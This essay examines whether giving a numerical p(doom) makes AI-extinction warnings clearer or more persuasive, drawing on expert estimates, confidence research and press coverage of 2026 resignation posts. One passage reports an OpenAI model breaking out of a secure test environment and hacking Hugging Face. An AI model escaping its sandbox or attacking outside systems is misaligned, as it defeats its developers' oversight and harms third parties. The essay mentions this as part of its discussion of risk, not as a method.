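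Alexander thinks it's a mistake to infer from a probability how much evidence is behind it. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin you believe is biased if you don't know which side it favours, although you know much less about the second coin. He thinks a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence there is can ask. He also defends citing respected people's numbers, and compares saying that Yoshua Bengio puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% to saying that climatologists believe in global warming. Such a statement doesn't replace an argument, but people learn from it that someone knowledgeable has been convinced and has arguments they can look up.

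Alexander is right about what a probability means, but Gold's complaint is about how the public interprets one, and a newspaper reader can't ask Hinton a follow-up question. Psychologists have found that more exact estimates make speakers sound more confident. Nobody seems to have tested whether a round "10%" from an AI researcher makes people assume she has data, so Gold's claim is plausible but unproven. The comparison with climate science is also weaker than it looks. Nearly all climatologists agree that the world is warming, but estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differ by a factor of 100 or more, so it matters much more which expert a reader trusts.

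### Whether the number helps anyone decide

Harford doubts that knowing the exact probability would be enough to make a good decision. He describes a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even if they got the total right, they hadn't considered whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, which was what the company needed to know. Similarly, a government that knew the risk from AI was exactly 10% still wouldn't know whether the danger was more likely to come from an engineered virus or from an AI that escaped human control.

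Harford adds that some forecasts aren't attempts to predict anything. When King Louis XI of France planned to execute his astrologer, he asked the man to predict his own death. The astrologer saved his life by answering that he would die three days before the king. Hinton's 10–20% belongs in this category too, since he explains that he is trying to convey a serious risk, though his motive is nobler than the astrologer's. In Harford's terms it is a bid for attention, and he worries that attention to AI distracts people from nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. He is more positive about AIRO, the dashboard of forecasts by AI models, because it also covers disasters that kill about a thousand people. Such disasters can be observed, and we may learn something from them about larger ones.

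Liron Shapira, who hosts the debate show Doom Debates and asks his guests for their p(doom), defends the question on more modest grounds. He agrees that it would be a waste of time to debate whether the answer is 30% or 70%. But he says that more than a third of his guests either dispute the whole idea of such a probability or give a figure that he considers absurd, such as 0.1%. He estimates that the answer provides about one bit of information, which is as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. This fits his description of the guests. If a third of them fall outside the range of 10–90% and the rest fall inside it, learning which group a guest belongs to provides

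−⅓ log₂(⅓) − ⅔ log₂(⅔) ≈ 0.92 bits.

Shapira's best example is a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who disagreed about how governments should treat AI. He found the debate much clearer after Tegmark gave a p(doom) above 90% and Ball gave one below 0.1%. He thinks this gap explains why they favor different policies. People might instead settle on a policy first and choose a number to match, but either way the host and the audience learn early what kind of disagreement they are hearing.

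The charge of false precision hardly affects this use, because Shapira needs to know only whether a guest's answer is very low, very high or in between. He could get that by offering those three choices. His defence therefore supports asking people roughly how likely they think doom is, but it doesn't justify an answer as precise as "17%".

### Refusing to give a number

Huang says the warnings aren't based on science, but he also makes forecasts. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, quotes him as saying there is "a 0% chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world. He has no more data for this than Hinton has for 10%, and 0% is a far more extreme claim than "unlikely". Yann LeCun has said that any p(doom) is a wild guess, but also that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", Scribner reports. That comparison is also an estimate, because if the chance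 of a nuclear holocaust is 1%, it puts the chance of doom well below 1%.

Defenders of p(doom) conclude that people who refuse to give a number still have one in mind, and that "I'm somewhat concerned" expresses it less clearly. Critics can reply that "somewhat concerned" is obviously vague, while people who exchange percentages may not notice that they define doom differently.

The implicit number can also be much vaguer than the defenders suggest. Suppose a government rejects a pause in AI development because the delay would be as bad as a 3% chance of death. It needs to believe only that the risk is below 3%, and doesn't have to decide whether it is 2% or 0.0001%.

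A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected, more damagingly, that uncertainty about the risk also weakens their own case. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to *increase* the risk. They want policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked how they could be confident that restrictions are unnecessary if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether good policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

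Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the burden of proof is on whoever wants the restrictions. But the same principle could put the burden on a company that builds a system it can't show to be safe, because the company is also imposing a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a good reason not to treat 10% as a scientific finding, but it doesn't justify acting as if the risk were close to zero.

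### Ranges, reasons and conditions

Some of these problems have partial remedies. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters can keep publishing, but want them to explain clearly how they reached each forecast and what evidence they considered, so that policymakers can judge whether the forecast is good enough for the decision they face. They praise the persuasion tournament for publishing its participants' reasoning, and think policymakers should ignore surveys that present only the combined numbers.

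A range helps if it covers everything the speaker finds plausible. Hinton's 10–20% doesn't, because he would say only that the chance was very likely between 1% and 99%. Someone who hears "10–20%" will probably think he has ruled out 5% and 40%. "At least a few percent, and possibly much more" would be closer to what he seems to believe.

Speakers should also say what they assume people will do about the danger, but this is harder for AI than for other risks. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact by assuming nobody tries to deflect it, whereas AI has no such natural starting point. If people do nothing, there is no AI and no risk. If companies carry on as normal, they will do some safety work anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions. The reader concludes that probabilities are useless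 here. That seems too strong, since a forecaster can compare two specific futures, such as one with a particular law and one without it, and a legislator deciding how to vote needs that comparison.

### Probability and confidence

The most developed remedy is to state the probability and the speaker's confidence in it separately. Confidence here means how sound a basis the speaker has for the estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, divide it into three parts:

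- how reliable the evidence is
- how widely reasonable people disagree
- how much the estimate is likely to change with further study

They illustrate the difference with two decisions by US presidents. In 2007 the director of the CIA, Michael Hayden, told George W. Bush that a reactor in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme. But analysts couldn't find the programme's other parts, so Hayden offered this only "with low confidence". Bush didn't bomb the reactor. It was still years from producing weapons-grade material, so the analysts could keep studying it. In 2011 Barack Obama had much less certain intelligence that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance at 95%, while the agency's deputy director said 60%. Obama ordered the raid because the analysts had run out of ways to learn more and bin Laden might leave.

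Alexander's coins show the same thing in numbers. Suppose the biased coin lands on its favoured side 80% of the time, and you don't know which side that is. Before any toss, the chance of heads is 50% for both coins. After you see one head, it is still 50% for the fair coin, but for the biased coin it rises to

(0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2²) ÷ 0.5 = 0.68, or 68%.

Alexander dislikes demands that people attach a second probability to their first, and he is right that the probability of heads is 50% for both a fair coin and one biased in an unknown direction. But someone deciding whether to bet now or wait also needs to know which kind of coin it is, because it's worth paying to watch a toss of the biased coin first, but not of the fair one.

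Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials use this information. They gave 223 national security professionals at the National War College three fictional scenarios, including a hostage rescue. Each scenario stated a probability, such as a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in a certain compound, followed by a short statement about each of the three parts of confidence. The experimenters randomly varied the probability and the three statements. All four affected the officials' answers, although the reliability of the evidence narrowly missed statistical significance on the main question of whether to approve the mission. The table shows how strongly the officials wanted to gather more information before deciding, on a seven-point scale.

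| | Further study could change the estimate | Further study wouldn't change it much |
|---|---|---|
| **Analysts disagree significantly** | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| **Analysts barely disagree** | 5.19 | 4.31 |

The officials were clearly more willing to decide only when the analysts agreed and had little more to learn. In a second experiment, 1,000 people without special training made political forecasts and rated each of the three parts of their confidence in them. They gave all three parts the same rating only 17% of the time, and the differences followed consistent patterns across questions, so ordinary people can tell the parts apart.

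Someone who used this method for AI might say: "I think there's about a 10% chance. I have little direct evidence, informed people's estimates range from far below 1% to above 90%, and I don't expect another year of study to settle it." This answers most of Shendruk and Gold's objections, because a listener can no longer mistake the 10% for a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the research, and think that forecasts of AI extinction have little evidence behind them and that forecasters disagree widely.

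The third part is a bigger problem for people who want to wait for better estimates. Few participants in the persuasion tournament changed their minds after months of debate, so another year of study might not change many either. Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive can change quickly. The AI Futures Project moved its dates a long way in three months in 2026. A government might therefore learn much more by waiting for news about timelines than by waiting for experts to agree on p(doom).

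Stating confidence honestly may also weaken a warning. An accurate statement about AI extinction puts readers in the same position as the officials in the top row of the table, who wanted more information whether or not further study was likely to help. An advocate of an expensive law may not welcome requests for more information.

### What survives being quoted

The officials in Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment read the statements for themselves. No published experiment seems to have tested whether readers still mention the speaker's confidence when they repeat an estimate. The press coverage of Hinton, Hubinger and Coxon provides some evidence about whether journalists repeat ranges, conditions and disclaimers, but only from a few cases.

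When Klein asked Huang about Hinton's 10–20% chance, Huang referred in his reply to "that 10 percent chance". Publications also differ on which outcome the estimate refers to. Fortune quotes it as the chance that AI takes over, Scribner describes it as the chance that AI causes societal collapse, and 凤凰网 reports it as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Hinton may have used different words on different occasions, but someone who reads only one of these articles can't tell that the outcome varies.

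A news report can even credit an estimate to the wrong person. The September article by 凤凰网 attributes Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years to Coxon.

Hinton's disclaimer has lasted better, perhaps because "wild guess" is short and memorable. Fortune and TechSpot both included it, and when reporting Huang's attack, Scribner added that Hinton had used the phrase on CNN, which Huang hadn't mentioned. But the disclaimer tends to come after the number. The web address of TechSpot's article includes the 10 and the 20 but not "just a wild guess", so people who see only the link miss the disclaimer.

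## Comparing warnings that gave a number with warnings that did not

Journalists have repeated Hinton's 10–20% and Hubinger's "more than 10%" many times, but the numbers may not be the reason people paid attention. Hinton has a Nobel Prize, so newspapers might have covered his warning even without a percentage. To judge whether a number helped, you need a similar warning without one. You then have to define uptake, count it for both warnings, and list every other difference between them, since any of them could explain the result.

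### Two posts on one evening

Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. In the third, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. Hubinger reposted the post 83 minutes later, said Coxon was correct, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

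The two posts are a good pair to compare because they make nearly the same claim and appeared on the same site the same evening. Anna Wang, who also works at Anthropic, posted a third warning about 15 hours after Hubinger, without giving a probability. She wrote that Coxon's view was common among her peers and that nobody yet had a viable scientific plan for the risks from self-improving AI. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces all three posts, with their counts about two days after the resignation.

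| | Coxon's third post | Hubinger's reply | Wang's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | None | More than 10% | None |
| Views | 24.1 million | 40.2 million | 2.0 million |
| Likes | 119,000 | 57,100 | 22,200 |
| Reposts | 13,800 | 9,280 | 4,010 |
| Replies per 100 likes | 1.1 | 8.2 | 3.8 |

Hubinger's post had two-thirds more views than Coxon's but fewer than half as many likes. Someone who picked the measure after seeing the table could argue that the 10% estimate helped or that it hurt, so the measure has to be chosen first. Hubinger's post also got many more replies per like, which often means readers are arguing with it. They may have been disputing the 10%, but they may also have been angry that he still worked for the company. Zeteo, in its own comment, ignored the percentage and asked why the person whose job is to find a plan doesn't have one.

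Wang's post is closer to Hubinger's in one way, since Wang and Hubinger were both staying at Anthropic, and Hubinger's had 20 times as many views. But Hubinger leads a team, replied much sooner, and wrote "kill all humans!" where Wang wrote about "risks". The most widely seen post, Coxon's opening post about "gambling with our lives", contained no probability. It had 169 million views by 13 September, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

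### How many headlines used the figure

A headline is a stricter test than a view count because it has room for only a few details, so an editor has to decide whether to include the figure. Web searches found 17 headlines about the episode from 9 to 17 September. Axios and *Fortune* each published three, and 11 other outlets published one each. The table shows what the headlines contained, and some appear in more than one row.

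| Content of the headline | Headlines out of 17 |
|---|---|
| AI could kill everyone, in any wording | 10 |
| Hubinger's phrase "kill all humans", or nearly the same words | 6 |
| The 10% figure | 4 |
| Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" | 4 |

The four warnings that gave the "more than 10%" figure include CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, which jokes that this is just below the New York Jets' odds of reaching the playoffs. All four also say that AI could kill people, a frightening claim that often appeared without the figure, as in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* by VandeHei and Allen (2026).

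The sample is too small and haphazard to show what share of all headlines included the figure. The search terms also affected the result. Three of the six headlines found by searching for Hubinger's name included the 10% figure, but none of the four found by searching for Coxon's did. Counting only headlines understates how far the figure spread, because at least six of the other 13 articles give it further down.

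The number gave journalists something extra to write about. Scribner's Axios article explained what p(doom) means and listed other people's estimates, and a second Axios article described the public's shock at learning that researchers calculate such odds. Later essays by Shendruk and Gold attacked the practice. A warning without a number, such as "AI could kill all humans", would probably not have prompted an explainer about p(doom). But this coverage was largely about the number, so it is better evidence that the term p(doom) spread than that anyone understood the argument behind it.

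### How the figure changed in retelling

Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to September 2036, while Coxon's "end of the decade" is about 2030. Several writers mixed the two up. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attaches Hubinger's figure to Coxon's name and deadline, although the article gets all three right. The summary of paddo's post applies the 10% to "this decade", and Shendruk made a similar mistake.

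The change of date makes the warning much stronger. If the risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean a chance of

1 − 0.9^0.43 ≈ 0.044, or about 4.4%,

by the end of 2030, which is 4.3 years after the post. A writer who keeps the 10% but moves the deadline to 2030 has more than doubled the risk for that period. Hubinger could have made the mistake less likely by writing "by 2036".

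Other retellings made the claim weaker or vaguer. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* by Maxwell (2026) drops "more than" from its headline, and its opening sentence adds a condition, "without proper safeguards", that isn't in Hubinger's post. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026) replaces the ten years with "soon". Scribner wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance", which could mean one in a billion.

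Coxon's warning also changed in the retelling, even though it gave no percentage. He reported what the people building AI believe, but *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) presented this as Coxon's own claim. A number gives writers one more detail to get wrong, but they can still misreport a warning that doesn't include one.

### What else was different

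Coxon's and Hubinger's posts were also part of the same event. Hubinger was confirming the warning that came with Coxon's resignation, and without his reply, Coxon might have seemed like one more unhappy former employee. Axios reports that the warning became "vastly more explosive" after Hubinger backed it. His reply combined a senior job, very blunt wording, an admission that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence, and a number, so we can't tell from the reaction which of these mattered.

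paddo thinks the confirmation mattered most. Safety researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, and their employers had stayed silent. This time several people who still worked at the companies agreed in public, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said days later that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. On this account the 10% strengthened the confirmation, but a plain "Jacob is correct" from the same person would have done much of the work.

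Public opinion had also changed. In July 2026 an OpenAI model had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, giving people a concrete example of AI acting against its developers' wishes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, adds that Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year. By September, 64% of people in one poll said building them rapidly was not a good thing. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, suggests that the public had been less receptive to earlier warnings. It also says that publicity helped, as *The Wall Street Journal* had an exclusive interview with Coxon and Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day.

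Earlier warnings give some idea of how much these circumstances mattered. Lichtenberg reports that Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million. Neither post gave a probability, but Coxon's opening post didn't either, so a number can't explain why his had at least 28 times as many views, except indirectly through Hubinger's reply. Other people had given estimates as high as Hubinger's without causing a similar panic.

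| | Smaller public reaction | Very large public reaction |
|---|---|---|
| **No probability** | Leike (2024), Sharma (February 2026) | Coxon (September 2026) |
| **Probability given** | Hinton's 10–20%, Amodei's 25% | Hubinger's "more than 10%" (September 2026) |

Warnings with a number sometimes drew a large reaction and sometimes a small one, as did warnings without a number. A number was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a large reaction, though it could still have made one more likely. Hinton and Amodei gave their estimates in interviews rather than posts, so there are no view counts to measure how much smaller the reaction to them was.

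Luck makes any single comparison hard to interpret. Lichtenberg describes an "information cascade", in which people copy what others have visibly done instead of relying on their own judgement. A post that happens to get early attention can then spread far more widely than an identical post that doesn't. If luck can multiply an audience by ten and giving a probability estimate doubles it, detecting the estimate's effect would take dozens of pairs of posts.

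X could run a better test by comparing how fast Coxon's posts spread in the 83 minutes before Hubinger replied with how fast they spread afterwards. If they were already spreading at their peak rate before the reply, Hubinger's number can't have started the surge. A jump afterwards would show that the reply mattered, but not whether the effect came from the 10% estimate, Hubinger's job or the rest of his wording.

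### Famous warnings without a probability

A list of famous warnings that contain no number can mislead readers about whether numbers help warnings spread, because it leaves out all the warnings that nobody noticed. Suppose the full record looked like this, with invented figures.

| | Warnings issued | Became famous | Share that became famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With a probability** | 20 | 2 | 10% |
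| **Without a probability** | 200 | 10 | 5% |

Ten of the 12 famous warnings give no probability, yet including a probability doubles a warning's chance of becoming famous. Famous examples can therefore show that an argument can spread without a number, and sometimes how it spread, but not whether a number would have helped.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published one of the most successful warnings that gave no number. Its single 22-word sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. It was short enough for Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to read in full in her annual address to the European Parliament that September. In the same speech she called for an international panel on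 AI like the one on climate change.

Leaving out a probability also made the statement easier to sign. A table in Shendruk's essay lists Sam Altman's p(doom) as above 0%, Amodei's as 10–25%, and Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks's as above 80%. All three signed, but they could hardly have agreed on a figure. Readers can tell from the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war how seriously to take the risk, without needing a number. The signatures probably explain much of the attention the statement got, though, since the same sentence from unknown graduate students would have been easy to ignore.

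*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 bestseller by Yudkowsky and Soares, has no percentage in its title but makes a definite prediction that everyone will die if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to give a date, and argue that people can sometimes predict how a process will end without knowing when or by what route, as with an ice cube dropped into hot water.

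Neither author objects to probabilities in general. Soares estimated the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises, and Yudkowsky thinks a useful estimate has to depend on what people do about the danger. The book's title begins with that condition, "If Anyone Builds It." Other people still assign Yudkowsky a number, and Shendruk's table lists him at above 95%.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a poor test of whether an argument needs a strong estimate, because its title already expresses one. Changing "everyone dies" to a 95% chance that everyone dies would weaken the claim and make the title worse. A fair test would compare a percentage with words that readers take to mean about the same probability. The book also had well-known authors and a preorder campaign, so its sales can't show how much the wording mattered.

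*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, argues that humans could permanently lose their influence without any AI launching a sudden takeover, but it gives no overall probability of this happening. The paper argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over those roles, the people in charge have less reason to care what everyone else wants. Researchers now commonly use the paper's title as the name for this kind of risk.

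A p(doom) would fit the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* badly, because humans lose influence by degrees and no particular day marks the catastrophe. The paper is a useful contrast to Carlsmith's report, which is also a long argument for specialists. People who summarise Carlsmith tend to repeat his 5% and leave out some of the premises behind it, whereas people who summarise *Gradual Disempowerment* can repeat only its name or its reasoning. Someone could check which they choose by recording whether the first 50 papers that cite each work describe its reasoning. If many papers give only the name *Gradual Disempowerment*, then a catchy title can displace an argument just as a number can.

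### What made Timothy Gowers look again

We can't tell from view counts and citations what changed anyone's mind. In his October 2026 essay, the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes how he came to take extinction risk more seriously, and other people's probability estimates play almost no part in his account.

Gowers had discussed the subject with Yudkowsky for three hours in January 2025, in a recording that was never released. He was not persuaded, and climate change remained his "anxiety of choice". His main argument then was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill us. He now regards this as an objection people think of when they first consider the issue, and one that others worked out replies to long ago.

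The change began with people Gowers respected. Jacob Tsimerman won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. When Tsimerman invited Gowers onto an advisory panel in September, Gowers decided he ought to think harder about the risk. He then learned disturbing details of the Hugging Face incident that he had been "too lazy" to read about. At a conference dinner, another mathematician, Jessica Wang, gave him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He finished it within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected.

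The essay does mention a high probability, but only in explaining why Gowers had avoided the subject, which was partly that he feared where it would lead. He asks whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could face his one-year-old grandson without making a big effort to reduce it. He had once avoided Peter Singer's book *Animal Liberation* for a similar reason, after hearing that nobody could read it and remain a meat eater. A frightening number might make some people act and others avoid the subject, and a count of views or headlines would miss the second group.

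This is one man's recollection, and people often don't know what influenced them. Gowers also knew that in some circles 30% "is not an extreme position", so other people's estimates may have helped convince him that the subject deserved attention. But if he ignored the numbers, it probably wasn't because percentages confused him, since he is a mathematician. His account suggests that a trusted colleague, a real incident and a book-length argument can persuade someone to take AI risk seriously, which is what a p(doom) is supposed to do.

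### Do critics discount arguments without numbers?

Some critics have rejected arguments about AI risk because the people making them hadn't quantified the risk. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2023 that nobody could foresee AI's effects well enough to single out extinction. On the podcast *EconTalk* that May, he asked why people who feared extinction hadn't produced a mathematical model of how it would happen, when researchers had models of climate change and COVID.

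Cowen wanted more than an estimate, which Carlsmith's report had already supplied two years earlier. A climate model calculates how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, and scientists can check its method against past temperatures. Nobody can check Carlsmith's judgements that way. Jones's later economic model doesn't supply what Cowen wanted either, because it takes the probability of extinction as an input and doesn't explain how AI would kill everyone.

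Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. In their essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they complain that their critics have no standard argument or single text to answer, and that no evidence could prove the critics' stories wrong. A commenter accused them of accepting only empirical evidence. A p(doom) wouldn't satisfy that demand, since survival is compatible with both 10% and 90%. A prediction about what AI systems will do next year might satisfy it, because the prediction could turn out to be false.

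Critics of Coxon's posts didn't ask for a probability either. Forlini called his warning vague because he gave no examples of negligence, named no projects to shut down and proposed no legislation. She quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who wanted "actual proof and receipts". Hubinger gave a number, and Gold and Shendruk criticised him for having no data to support it. If Coxon had included the 10% in his posts, he would probably have faced the same criticism, and the number wouldn't have answered Forlini's.

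A percentage can do little to persuade a reader who doubts the reasoning, as Interconnects shows. It praises Hubinger for clearly saying "kill all humans", since people often mean different things by "existential risk", but still considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing. It takes AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure more seriously, and calls for AI companies to be more open about what their systems are doing so that more scientists can study them.

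Numbers do matter to people who need them for a calculation, such as Bates and Jones. But both had already decided that the subject was worth their time. Without a number, they could not use an argument, even if it convinced them.
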